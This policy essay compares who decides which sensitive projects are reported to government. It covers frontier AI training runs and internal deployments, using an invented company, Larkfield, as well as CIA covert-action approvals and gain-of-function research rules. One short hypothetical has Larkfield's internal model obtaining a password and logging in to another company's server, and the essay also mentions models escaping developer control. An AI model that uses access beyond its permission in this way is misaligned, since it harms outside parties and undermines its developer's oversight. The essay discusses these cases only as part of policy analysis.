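# Who decides which sensitive projects must be reported to government: the organisation's judgement, fixed rules or government review

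## What does it mean to decide which projects are reported?

Governments learn of most dangerous or politically delicate projects because somebody reports them, and the rules and habits that determine what gets reported differ from field to field. Banks file reports on large cash payments, laboratories submit some experiments with dangerous pathogens for review, and for much of the Cold War the CIA chose which of its covert operations to put before a White House committee. Since 2023 governments have been writing reporting rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

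Larkfield AI, an invented company, has booked the computers for a training run that starts in June and will produce its largest model yet. About 300 of its engineers already use another new model every day to write code and launch experiments, and nobody outside the company has seen it. Someone has to decide whether the training run and this second model must be reported to government. That could be Larkfield itself, an official, an outside assessor, or whoever wrote a rule in advance.

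### Training runs and deployments

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training feeds data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its output. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes one, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that run, however fast they are performed. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that recurs in American AI rules. Larkfield's June run will take 2 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 6 × 10^25 for the model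 its engineers already use.

Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. Internal deployment means using it inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this from development because the system is already doing useful work for the company. The internal version may also be riskier than the public one. Companies often keep "helpful-only" variants, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests, and they may let an internal model change experimental code or start training runs, which no customer could do.

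Internal use of a model can last for months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic had an early version of its Mythos Preview model in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Internal use often has no clear starting date. A few researchers try a model, more of them come to rely on it, and eventually the company could not easily do without it. This makes a reporting rule harder to draft, because the rule must specify when the duty to report begins.

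### Two questions inside one

Asking if reporting should be mandatory raises two separate questions. The first is who judges whether a project falls under the scheme. The second is whether the company must submit a project that does.

Larkfield works under a discretionary threshold if it judges for itself whether a project is sensitive enough to report. A fixed trigger replaces that judgement with a measurable condition set in advance, such as 10^26 FLOP. Designation means that a government body decides that a particular model or project is covered. An outside assessor, such as an auditor, can also decide. Any of these methods can be used in a voluntary or compulsory scheme.

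| Who judges that the project is covered | If submission is voluntary | If submission is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | It decides that its internal model is sensitive and writes to the agency of its own accord. | It must report any model in "extensive" internal use, and it decides whether 300 engineers amount to that. |
| A fixed trigger of 10^26 FLOP | It has pledged to report runs above the line, and can break the pledge without penalty. | It must report the June run. It need not mention the internal model. |
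| A government agency | An official asks about the internal model, and Larkfield may decline to answer. | The agency designates the internal model, and Larkfield must file a report. |
| An outside assessor | The auditor advises telling the agency, and Larkfield may shelve the advice. | The auditor's finding obliges Larkfield to report, whether or not it agrees. |

Several of these combinations exist in law or in draft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main state laws on frontier AI, both refer to models that a company uses "extensively" in-house, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines the word. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, used a fixed trigger of 10^26 operations. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers back a voluntary pledge with a sum paid up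 front, which they would get back in stages as they took part in good faith.

The reporting scheme most likely to mislead is a compulsory one in which each company decides whether it is covered. The scheme appears to impose a firm duty, but a company that decides it is out of scope has no duty to report, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it decided correctly or just chose the convenient answer. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite research on an earlier New York AI rule that left this decision to the regulated firms, and warn of "widespread null compliance", where hardly any firms file because hardly any accept that the rule applies to them.

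A fixed trigger still involves the company, because somebody has to count the operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing compute rules rely on figures the companies report themselves. Still, misstating a number is different from misjudging what "extensive" means. Heim and Koessler note that a third party, such as the firm renting out the computers, could check the number without learning how the model works.

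### Reporting, review and approval

A reporting duty requires a company to tell a government body something, but does not give that body the power to stop the project. A review goes further because somebody outside the project team examines the project, and may or may not be able to refuse it. If the project cannot go ahead until the reviewer agrees, the review is an approval. Under mandatory review, every project in a defined class goes to the reviewer, whether or not the organisation considers it sensitive.

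Under a reporting duty, Larkfield sends in its plans for the June run and starts in June without waiting for approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme in which a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee the development and deployment of any model planned to exceed 10^26 FLOP and would have to certify it. Larkfield's June run would need that certificate, but its internal model would not. Arguments against licensing, such as that officials would hold up research they do not understand, therefore have little force against a reporting duty. A reporting duty alone also cannot guarantee that dangerous models will be stopped.

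Reports can have effects even if officials cannot veto a project. Kolt and colleagues expect that officials who learn of a new cyber or biological capability could propose further tests, and that developers who know they must disclose their safety results will be less likely to cut corners. Whether these effects are enough depends on what else the officials can do.

One party can also judge a project, another receive the reports and a third have the power to stop it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would require registered outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. To halt a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or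 seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

### Projects and events

Some reporting duties cover a project, meaning a training run or a model in use, while others cover an event in which something has gone wrong. Kolt and colleagues want developers to describe the compute, data, training objectives and techniques for a planned training run. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers should disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models in internal use. A project report can also cover a continuing practice. In October 2026, for example, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would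 require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

Event reports come later. Suppose Larkfield's internal model obtains a password it should not have and logs in to another company's server. If the law counts this as a critical safety incident, a serious event that frontier developers must report, Larkfield would have 72 hours to report it in New York, once the state's law takes effect in January 2027, and 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Under a scheme that covers only events, government would first hear of the model through this report. Kwon and Casper object that regulators who rely on incident reports may learn of the accident but know nothing of the months that led up to it.

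Bommasani and colleagues make a fair case for event reports. Officials need not list every possible harm beforehand, and a company has to do the work of reporting only when something happens. But people under-report even when the law requires them to report, as they do with adverse reactions to vaccines.

The question of who decides arises for both kinds of report. Larkfield has to decide whether the login was an incident or a bug, and when a changed model is different enough to need a new project report. Delaney and colleagues, who wrote their guide mainly for developers' own safety teams, recommend a report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use, with quarterly reports as a backstop. In the first step of their procedure, the developer itself judges whether the system poses a higher risk than anything it has released.

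### Two ways to get it wrong

Any method of choosing which projects to report will miss some sensitive ones and include some harmless ones. Heim and Koessler describe this trade-off for compute thresholds, where a low threshold covers models that pose little risk and a high one misses risky models.

The harm from a missed report falls mostly on people outside the company. For an internal model, the harms Delaney and colleagues have in mind include theft of the model and its use in a large cyberattack or to develop a biological weapon. Officials are also worse off because they have to respond to an emergency with no warning.

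A needless report takes up the company's staff time and exposes some of its secrets, and the burden is heavier for a small firm. The agency also has to process the report. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits probably far exceed that. They also warn that overly broad criteria can drown "signal in noise". An agency that receives enough needless reports can leave an important one unread, which has the same result as never receiving it.

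Because these costs fall on different parties, the parties will set different thresholds for reporting. As a made-up example, suppose a report on the internal model costs Larkfield $200,000 to prepare and the agency $50,000 to read. An accident with the model would do $1 billion of damage, of which Larkfield would bear $50 million. If everyone's costs are counted, the report is worth making when it has more than a 1-in-4,000 chance of averting the accident. Larkfield, counting only its own costs, would want a chance better than 1 in 250. An agency that counted all the damage but none of Larkfield's preparation costs would demand the report at any chance above 1 in 20,000.

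Penalties narrow the gap, though perhaps not by much. The Paypers gives $1 million as the maximum fine for a first violation in New York. Leaving the accident aside, a fine of that size outweighs the $200,000 saved only if Larkfield puts its chance of being caught above one in five. Larkfield might not put the chance that high for a model that no outsider has seen.

### Who knows, and who has reason to keep quiet

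The first argument for letting the company judge is that it knows more about its projects than outsiders do. Larkfield has the test results and the logs, and can ask its engineers what the model did last week. Outsiders can learn about a released model from customers' complaints and researchers' tests, but they have almost no information about an internal one. Even *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, acknowledges a significant information gap about how companies arrange it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi (2026) describes California's law as responding to this imbalance by relying on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and by giving government bodies the means to check. However, Bommasani and colleagues think developers alone cannot fully understand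 the risks of a technology this new and this widely used.

The same company has reasons to say less than it knows, and Kolt and colleagues list four. A report may leak trade secrets, damage the company's reputation or help people who sue it, and a company that reports while its rivals stay silent bears those risks alone. They add that a duty to disclose safety test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously, and so to know less themselves. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, internal deployment is itself commercially attractive because it lets a company speed up its own research out of sight of competitors and overseers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats incentives like these as a reason to specify in detail what companies must disclose.

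Some of the reluctance to disclose is legitimate, because a detailed account of Larkfield's safeguards against rogue employees would help such an employee get around them. Delaney and colleagues would therefore put that material in a confidential annex for the regulator.

An agency has fewer reasons than a developer to keep quiet, but it also has much less information. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about a system's compute and uses to establish that the system falls under its authority, but often cannot compel those facts until it has established that authority. New York's registration requirement solves part of this problem by producing a list of developers, but the list does not show what they run internally. An agency with full power to designate Larkfield's model would still have to find out that the model existed.

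## How did the CIA choose which covert operations to submit for approval?

Between 1948 and 1974, the White House committees that oversaw the CIA's covert operations saw mainly what the CIA chose to show them. Covert operations are meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's part in them. Examples include subsidising a political party, planting a newspaper story and arming guerrillas. Most of the public evidence comes from a Senate committee led by Frank Church, which investigated the intelligence agencies for 15 months in 1975 and 1976.

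### A committee without criteria

In December 1947 the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, told the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA, to begin covert psychological operations. Its directive, NSC 4-A, required the Director to keep in touch with the State and Defense Departments and make sure his operations fitted American policy, but it set out no procedure for approving them. According to the *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's documentary series, the CIA got the job partly because it controlled "unvouchered funds", money it could spend with little risk of exposure in Washington.

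The State Department soon decided the work was too important to leave to the CIA alone. NSC 10/2, which replaced the first directive in June 1948, extended the mission to sabotage, economic warfare and support for resistance movements. It also led to a panel of State and Defense representatives who discussed new proposals but had no power to approve or refuse them. From 1949 to 1952 the Director approved 81 projects on his own authority.

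President Eisenhower began to narrow this freedom with NSC 5412 in March 1954. A revised version, NSC 5412/2, followed in December 1955. It gave representatives of the president and the Secretaries of State and Defense, meeting with the Director, the power to approve covert operations. This group became the Special Group. It was supposed to review every major covert programme in advance, but nobody defined "major". The CIA's *Coordination and Policy Approval of Covert Operations*, prepared for a government inquiry in 1967, acknowledges that the Director chose what to submit at his own discretion. In another internal memorandum that year, CIA staff described the procedure between 1955 and March 1963 as "somewhat cloudy" and based on the Director's "value judgments".

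A practical reason for leaving the initiative with the CIA was that Special Group members from other departments often could not tell whether a proposed operation was feasible. The group also met rarely at first. The Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976) suggests this may reflect the close relationship between Eisenhower, his Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, and Dulles's brother Allen, the Director of the CIA. In 1959 the group began meeting weekly, and the CIA began submitting a wider range of projects even though the directive had not changed.

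### The criteria of 1963

When President Kennedy took office in January 1961, the Special Group's meetings moved to the White House, and his national security adviser chaired them. After the CIA-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs that April, Kennedy tightened control and heard about proposals more often. The criteria for submitting operations became more formal in 1963, but the surviving accounts differ on what they were and who applied them.

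According to *Foreign Relations*, the Special Group developed informal criteria based on a project's risk, chance of success, potential for exposure, political sensitivity and cost. The CIA adopted $25,000 as the cost threshold. *Change and Routinization, 1961-1970*, a Church Committee staff history of the agency, adds that the specific criteria were not in writing. Projects at or above that threshold went to the group, and CIA officials themselves judged how risky a project was.

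The CIA paper, however, describes a written internal instruction dated 4 March 1963. Under it, the Director still decided what to submit, usually on the basis of political sensitivity, although he could also submit a programme just because it involved unusually large sums. The instruction listed types of work that would generally need the group's approval, including attempts to influence political parties or leaders, economic action against or in support of governments, and paramilitary programmes. The two accounts are consistent if the written instruction left out the $25,000 figure. The agency's description of its own instruction is the better evidence of who decided, so the Director's role in choosing projects did not end in 1963, although he had more guidance from then on.

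The $25,000 threshold was the closest this system came to a fixed rule, but low-cost operations could still cause serious political damage. Wymberley Coerr, an official in the State Department's intelligence bureau, raised this problem in December 1969 when he read a draft directive requiring approval for "all major covert action programs". He wrote that the agencies had never agreed on what "major" meant, and that there was "no necessary relationship between the dollar costs and potential political costs". He wanted "politically sensitive" instead. President Nixon signed the directive in February 1970 as *National Security Decision Memorandum 40*, with the words "major and/or politically sensitive". This covered more operations than either term alone, but the Director still had to decide which operations fit the description.

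The directive also renamed the 303 Committee the 40 Committee, because the press had mentioned the old name. The committee had been called the Special Group until 1964, when it was renamed after a book made that name public. The Director remained a member throughout, so the head of the agency that proposed the operations also sat on the committee that approved them.

Officials below the Director made many of the decisions. Until about 1960, the head of the CIA's clandestine service or his assistant approved every project. The projects then became too numerous for one or two people to handle, so the agency let division chiefs and the heads of its overseas stations approve some of them, depending on cost and risk. Most proposals came from those divisions and stations, so the same office could propose an operation and rate its risk.

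### How many projects reached the committee

The CIA's 1967 paper gives the following counts, which the Church Committee reproduced.

| Period | Who approved | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–1952, Truman | The Director alone | 81 |
| 1953–1954, Eisenhower | The Director, in coordination with a National Security Council board | 66 |
| March 1955 to January 1961, Eisenhower | A National Security Council board, then the Special Group | 104 |
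| 1961–1963, Kennedy | The Special Group | 163 |
| 1963 to February 1967, Johnson | The Special Group, renamed the 303 Committee | 142 |

The last three figures equal roughly one and a half approvals a month under Eisenhower, almost five under Kennedy and between three and four under Johnson. Most of Kennedy's presidency, when the rate was highest, came before the instruction of March 1963, so regular meetings and an attentive president may have done more than written criteria to bring projects before the committee. The comparison is loose because the totals may include second approvals of old projects, and because the CIA increasingly split large programmes into separate projects.

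These counts do not show how many projects the committee never saw. The best early evidence on this is a 1963 CIA study of 550 existing projects, which found that the Special Group had separately approved or reapproved 86 of them (16 percent) between January and the start of December 1962. The Church Committee reviewed the several thousand covert projects undertaken since 1961 and concluded that the Special Group and its successors had considered only 14 percent individually.

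Histories of the subject also give a higher figure, about 25 percent for the 40 Committee, and *Foreign Relations* attributes it to the Church Committee. The Church Committee's report was quoting the CIA's 1972 *Covert Action Manual*, which put the share at "about one-fourth". The higher figure is therefore the agency's description of its own practice, while the 14 percent comes from the Senate's review. The two figures need not conflict, since they may cover different years and count projects differently.

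The manual also contains the best defence of the low percentage. The CIA might have a separate project for each journalist or newspaper it could use in a propaganda campaign, while the 40 Committee considered the campaign as a whole. On this account, the committee could have seen one project in four and still approved the policy behind nearly all of them. By the same reasoning, reviewing each press contact would have wasted the committee's time.

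That defence has some force, but it depends on the CIA having put all the important matters before the committee. In a February 1967 memorandum, CIA staff acknowledged that a list of Special Group approvals "in no way reflects the totality of significant CIA activities". The list left out espionage and counterintelligence (work against foreign intelligence services), which the approval procedure generally did not cover. Yet paying a dissident leader for information may also support the leader's cause. McGeorge Bundy, who had chaired the Special Group, later testified that the distinction between covert action and espionage or counterintelligence needed re-examination.

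The CIA's choice of what to submit mattered more because the committee did not approve everything. CIA records show that the committee questioned, amended and sometimes rejected proposals. Objections from the State Department changed or stopped some plans to influence foreign elections. The committee also occasionally overruled the Director's objections and told the CIA to carry out an operation. In the early 1970s the committee began handling most of its business by quick telephone votes, but it still met in person for major new ventures and held nine meetings on Angola in 1975.

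### Were the unreviewed projects low in risk?

The Church Committee described the projects that escaped individual review as low in risk and cost. Its examples were a routine press placement and the development of an "agent of influence", a person who can sway opinion or policy abroad. But CIA officials had assigned the ratings, and in several cases they were badly wrong. The committee's description therefore does not establish that the CIA was sorting its projects sensibly, or that the 14 percent figure is no cause for alarm.

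One of those cases began when the CIA recruited an agent, codenamed QJ/WIN, to find people with criminal connections in Europe for possible "multi-purpose use". Recruiting a foreign agent was the kind of small project that the CIA could approve internally. The agency later considered using QJ/WIN in ZR/RIFLE, a project to provide a standing capability for assassination. Two other agents, first handled as individual projects, also became involved in plots to kill foreign leaders. The National Security Council apparently approved none of these specific projects, although several senior CIA officials testified that the projects fell within general policy it had approved. A project that looked minor when officials assessed it could therefore become dangerous once someone found a new use for it.

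The plot to kill Fidel Castro with the help of underworld figures is harder to explain as a mistake about risk, because nobody could have thought that trying to kill a head of government was politically trivial. *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, a chapter of the Church Committee's earlier report on assassination plots, records that CIA officials decided not to inform the Special Group. With better criteria, the CIA might have submitted the ZR/RIFLE project to the Special Group once the project's purpose was clear, but better criteria would have done little to stop officials who had already decided not to inform the group.

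Political sensitivity was the chief reason to submit an operation for approval, but it was also a reason to tell as few people as possible, so the operations that most needed outside review also had the strongest argument for avoiding it. The Church Committee found that the number of people consulted could fall sharply for highly sensitive proposals, and that sometimes even the American ambassador in the country concerned was not consulted.

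Senior officials had their own reasons not to ask about operations. Under the doctrine of "plausible denial", officials arranged operations so that the United States, and later the president personally, could deny responsibility. Richard Helms, a former CIA Director, described the Special Group as a "circuit-breaker" that kept failures from exploding "in the President's face". Subordinates sometimes withheld details from their superiors so that the superiors could deny knowing them. Witnesses disagreed about whether the president always knew of operations. Bromley Smith, who served on the National Security Council staff from 1958 to 1969, said that the government was authorised to do some things without advising the president. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, said that the president had approved every operation during Kissinger's time in Washington, and almost certainly before it.

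### The president's bypass in Chile

President Nixon ordered the largest known bypass of the 40 Committee. In 1970 he instructed the CIA to promote a military coup in Chile to keep Salvador Allende, who had won the presidential election, from taking office, and he told CIA officials not to consult the committee. A rule requiring the CIA to submit every operation to the committee would not have solved this problem, because the decision to bypass it was Nixon's rather than the Director's, and the committee itself rested on a directive that Nixon had signed.

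An existing outside panel was no more effective. Kissinger, then national security adviser, asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens, to examine whether the CIA had failed to foresee Allende's victory. The board requested the minutes of the 40 Committee and the National Security Council, did not get them and dropped the inquiry.

The Castro and Chile cases need different remedies. To catch the Castro plot, someone outside the CIA had to be able to learn what the agency was doing without relying on its officers to volunteer it. For Chile, the CIA had to have a duty to report to a body that the president did not control.

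### From annual reviews to presidential findings

The Nixon administration had already introduced an annual review in October 1969, according to *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The 303 Committee had to review every operation it had approved, and any operation that went 12 months without a review would end automatically. This reversed the usual default, under which an operation continued until somebody objected. Nixon's 1970 directive kept the annual review and made the Director responsible for ensuring it happened, but its text contains no termination clause.

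In practice the reviews were weak. The Church Committee called them little more than "pro forma exercises" and found that members of the approving committee often handled them by telephone. The deadline did little if a short phone call was enough to meet it. The CIA replied that the members' staff had a chance to examine the annual reports in draft. Even so, some operations lingered for 20 to 25 years, and some, such as those in Italy, appeared to end only when they were exposed. The rule also applied only to operations the committee had already approved, so it didn't cover the majority, which the CIA had never submitted.

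Congress went further in December 1974 with the Hughes-Ryan amendment to the Foreign Assistance Act. The CIA could now spend money on a covert operation only if the president had found it "important to the national security" and six congressional committees received a report "in a timely manner". The president could no longer plausibly claim ignorance, and the law would now require an operation like the one in Chile to be reported to committees that he could not order to stay out of it. The committees could not veto an operation, however, and the Director did not think he had to tell them before it began.

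The CIA still sorted projects to some extent after Hughes-Ryan. By its own account, it submitted some projects individually and sent the rest to the president and the congressional committees as a group, in "collective, omnibus form". Every project was formally covered, but the smaller ones still got less individual attention. The Church Committee concluded in 1976 that the criteria for bringing operations before the executive were "still inadequate". In February 1976, President Ford replaced the 40 Committee with an Operations Advisory Group, which had to hold formal meetings and left the final decision to the president.

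### What "significant" leaves to the agencies

Present law treats covert action differently from other intelligence work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). For covert action, the president must make a finding that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. If there is no time to write the finding down first, it must be put in writing within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise an operation after the fact. The president must notify the congressional intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving the operation. In extraordinary circumstances, he may limit the notice to eight senior members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight. After 180 days, he must either give the full committees access to the finding or explain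 why not.

Small or low-cost covert operations are not exempt. Because the law covers every operation in a defined class, it leaves the agency much less discretion than the old practice did, but somebody must still decide whether an operation belongs to the class. For instance, traditional military activities and routine support for them are exempt. Congress has voiced concern that the armed forces overuse the label "operational preparation of the environment", which falls within that exemption, and so avoid oversight by the intelligence committees.

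Agencies have more discretion over what to report for intelligence work other than covert action. The law requires them to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about any "significant anticipated intelligence activity". Under the directive that implements this duty, the agency concerned determines which activities are reportable. The directive narrows that judgement with examples, such as activities with a significant, foreseeable risk of exposure and loss of life, or those likely to have a major impact on foreign policy. Notice is generally due within 14 days of a final determination that a significant activity should be reported, so the deadline does not apply until the agency makes that determination.

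Agencies can fail to meet even the stricter duty, which requires them to notify Congress of covert action regardless of its significance. *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reported that in May 2007 the House Intelligence Committee disclosed that the intelligence agencies had not told Congress about a "significant" covert action. The agencies said the failure was inadvertent, but the committee said it violated the law either way. In response, the committee proposed that the CIA's inspector general audit every covert action programme at least once every three years. Such audits would give someone other than an operation's managers a reason to look for missing reports, although an inspector working from a list of known programmes could still miss an unlisted one.

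### Applying the covert action model to government AI

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, has proposed extending this model to the government's own use of AI. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) suggests a law for high-risk systems used by military and intelligence agencies. The law would cover tools that could start an armed conflict or use force on their own, tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, and tools that could cause dangerous international tension if an adversary discovered them. More generally, it would apply to any such system that posed a significant risk to life or a reasonably foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic or military relations.

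Before an agency could use such a tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination". The document would describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it. The president would also have to conclude that using the tool was lawful and necessary for national security, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Congressional committees would hear of the decision soon afterwards and receive updates on serious failures and significant changes. If this took too much of the president's time, Deeks would accept signatures from Cabinet members instead.

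Deeks's proposal puts responsibility on a named person, which the old committees deliberately avoided. But officials lower down would still have to recognise that a tool was risky enough to need a signature, and the phrase "significant risk" leaves them some of the discretion that intelligence agencies now have in interpreting "significant". Patel (2025) raises another difficulty in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the 2025 book in which Deeks develops the idea. Notification laws assume separate, identifiable actions, but an AI system that supports battlefield command may run around the clock, so Congress would have to specify which AI-assisted decisions or incidents required notice. Patel also doubts that members and their staff have the expertise to evaluate the notices.

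Deeks's law would bind the government as a user of AI, unlike laws that place duties on private developers. An agency's use of a tool would trigger the law, so a company could train a powerful model, or use it internally for months, without anyone having to make a determination. A president can order an agency to explain its system and can dismiss an official who refuses, but the government needs a contract or a legal power to demand the same facts from a company. The two cases overlap when an agency buys its AI from a private firm. Deeks warns, in a passage Patel quotes, that such firms could misrepresent how reliable their systems are or "resist sharing their data or algorithms with the government".

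## What happened when laboratories and chemical companies judged their own work?

Unlike the CIA, most universities and chemical companies are outside the government that oversees them, yet both have had to judge under American rules whether their own work is dangerous enough to report. In biology, the government has rewritten its rules several times since 2012, and outsiders still cannot tell how many risky projects the reviewers missed. In chemicals, one reporting duty has applied since 1977, and an amnesty in the 1990s gave unusually direct evidence of how much companies had held back.

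### Screening experiments against a list

Two experiments published in 2012 showed how to alter a dangerous strain of avian influenza so that it could pass between mammals. Such research can help scientists recognise a coming pandemic, but it could also help someone start one. Officials call it dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, safety or national security.

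The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) introduced regular review of government-funded and government-conducted research on certain high-consequence pathogens. A second policy, in 2014, set out the duties of the universities and other institutions that received the funding.

The screen used a list of 15 pathogens and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, and a list of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. A researcher working with a listed agent had to identify any experiment that might fall into one of the seven kinds. A committee at the institution then assessed the risk and, if the work was of concern, drew up a plan to reduce the risk. The funding agency had to approve the plan, and agencies regularly sent the White House a list of the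 projects.

Checking a project against the first list took almost no judgement, since a laboratory either works with Ebola or does not. The second list required much more judgement, because the researcher had to predict what an experiment might produce. A committee at the same institution checked that prediction.

The screen did not cover research on anything outside the list. Every agent on the list also appeared on the government's larger list of "select agents", which laboratories may hold only if they register and accept inspections. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported officials' view that making the virus behind COVID-19 a select agent would have burdened the clinics and testing laboratories responding to the pandemic. The law let the health department waive the select-agent requirements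 in an emergency, but for at most 60 days. A list is easy to apply, but officials may be especially slow to add a new pathogen while it is spreading quickly.

### Three referrals in nearly five years

In autumn 2014 the government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. These experiments are one type of "gain-of-function" research, which gives a microorganism new or stronger properties. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 21 projects or awards that included such experiments.

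The pause gave officials time to design a further review. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, concluded that a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need further review. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework the following year. It defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to be both "highly transmissible" and "highly virulent" in humans, and an enhanced one as a pathogen that somebody had made more transmissible or virulent. The framework excluded pathogens found in nature, surveillance work and vaccine production.

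Under this framework the funding agency, rather than the laboratory, decided which proposals needed the extra review. If the agency was considering funding a proposal that was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to a departmental panel. The panel weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation, which the agency could decline to follow. The panel could not choose to review a proposal that the agency had not referred.

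By September 2022 the panel had received three proposals, all concerning influenza and all from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), one of the 27 institutes and centres that make up NIH. NIH had first funded two of them in 2013. The 2014 pause applied to both, and the panel let them continue in 2018. The panel judged the third acceptable with added precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

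NIH may have made only three referrals in nearly five years because few proposals qualified, rather than because it was hiding any. The definition was narrow, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that it had received no requests to fund such work. Some researchers may also have redesigned their experiments to avoid the review, as happened with the third proposal. Comparing the referrals with the 21 projects caught by the pause doesn't show which explanation is right, because the pause covered milder enhancements that the 2017 definition excluded. The Senate investigators who found that only 14 percent of the CIA's covert projects had received individual approval could count the projects that the CIA had not submitted, but nobody had an equivalent count for pathogen research.

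GAO therefore looked at how the agencies made referrals instead of estimating how many they had missed. Its main criticism was that the framework never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told the auditors that some readers would take the phrase to mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not, while others would refer a proposal only if that result was certain. If a team put the chance of making a bird virus spread between mammals at 20 percent, neither reading would require a referral, even though few people would call a one-in-five chance of a new pandemic virus negligible.

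Health department and CDC officials accepted that the wording was open to interpretation and said more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined and adequate, but GAO pointed out that NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion. The guidance suggests that the official wording was too vague to use unaided, but it also makes it less likely that NIAID was reading the rule as narrowly as it could. NIAID also had a committee check its programme officers' judgements before making a referral, so the decision did not rest with one official who might want a project to go ahead.

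NIH had asked NSABB (2023) to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, and the board objected to its definition. The board's draft report of January 2023, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, warned that requiring a pathogen to be "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent "could result in overlooking some research". The board wanted the definition to include pathogens that were only moderately transmissible. On its account, an agency could apply the 2017 rule perfectly and still refer too little research. The board sent its final report to the health secretary in March, according to NIH's *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board* (2023).

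The reach of both the dual-use policies and the 2017 framework depended on federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) confirms that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research unless it involves a select agent. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, from a group that campaigns on the issue, describes a privately funded laboratory that planned to splice the original SARS virus with the one that causes COVID-19. The laboratory told the CDC voluntarily, and GAO acknowledged that the government would not otherwise have known. This laboratory used its discretion well, but it is unclear from one case how many others did not report such work.

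### From the 2024 policy to the current ban

In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy to replace the dual-use rules and the guidance behind the 2017 framework. It extended the dual-use screen from 15 agents to all select agents and some other dangerous pathogens. It also widened the definition of a pandemic pathogen to include those likely to cause moderate disease, much as NSABB had wanted. Researchers still made the first assessment, and a committee at their institution still checked it. Projects in the riskier of two categories then went to a departmental review.

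This arrangement was due to start on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. The order told officials to replace the 2024 policy and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. An NIH notice summarised by the University of Maine ended support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended it everywhere else. NIH also told all its grant holders to review their own ongoing research. Even the emergency halt therefore began with laboratories judging their own work, because NIH did not know in enough detail what they were all doing.

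The replacement came more than a year later. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this research by seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it resist treatment, and the work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

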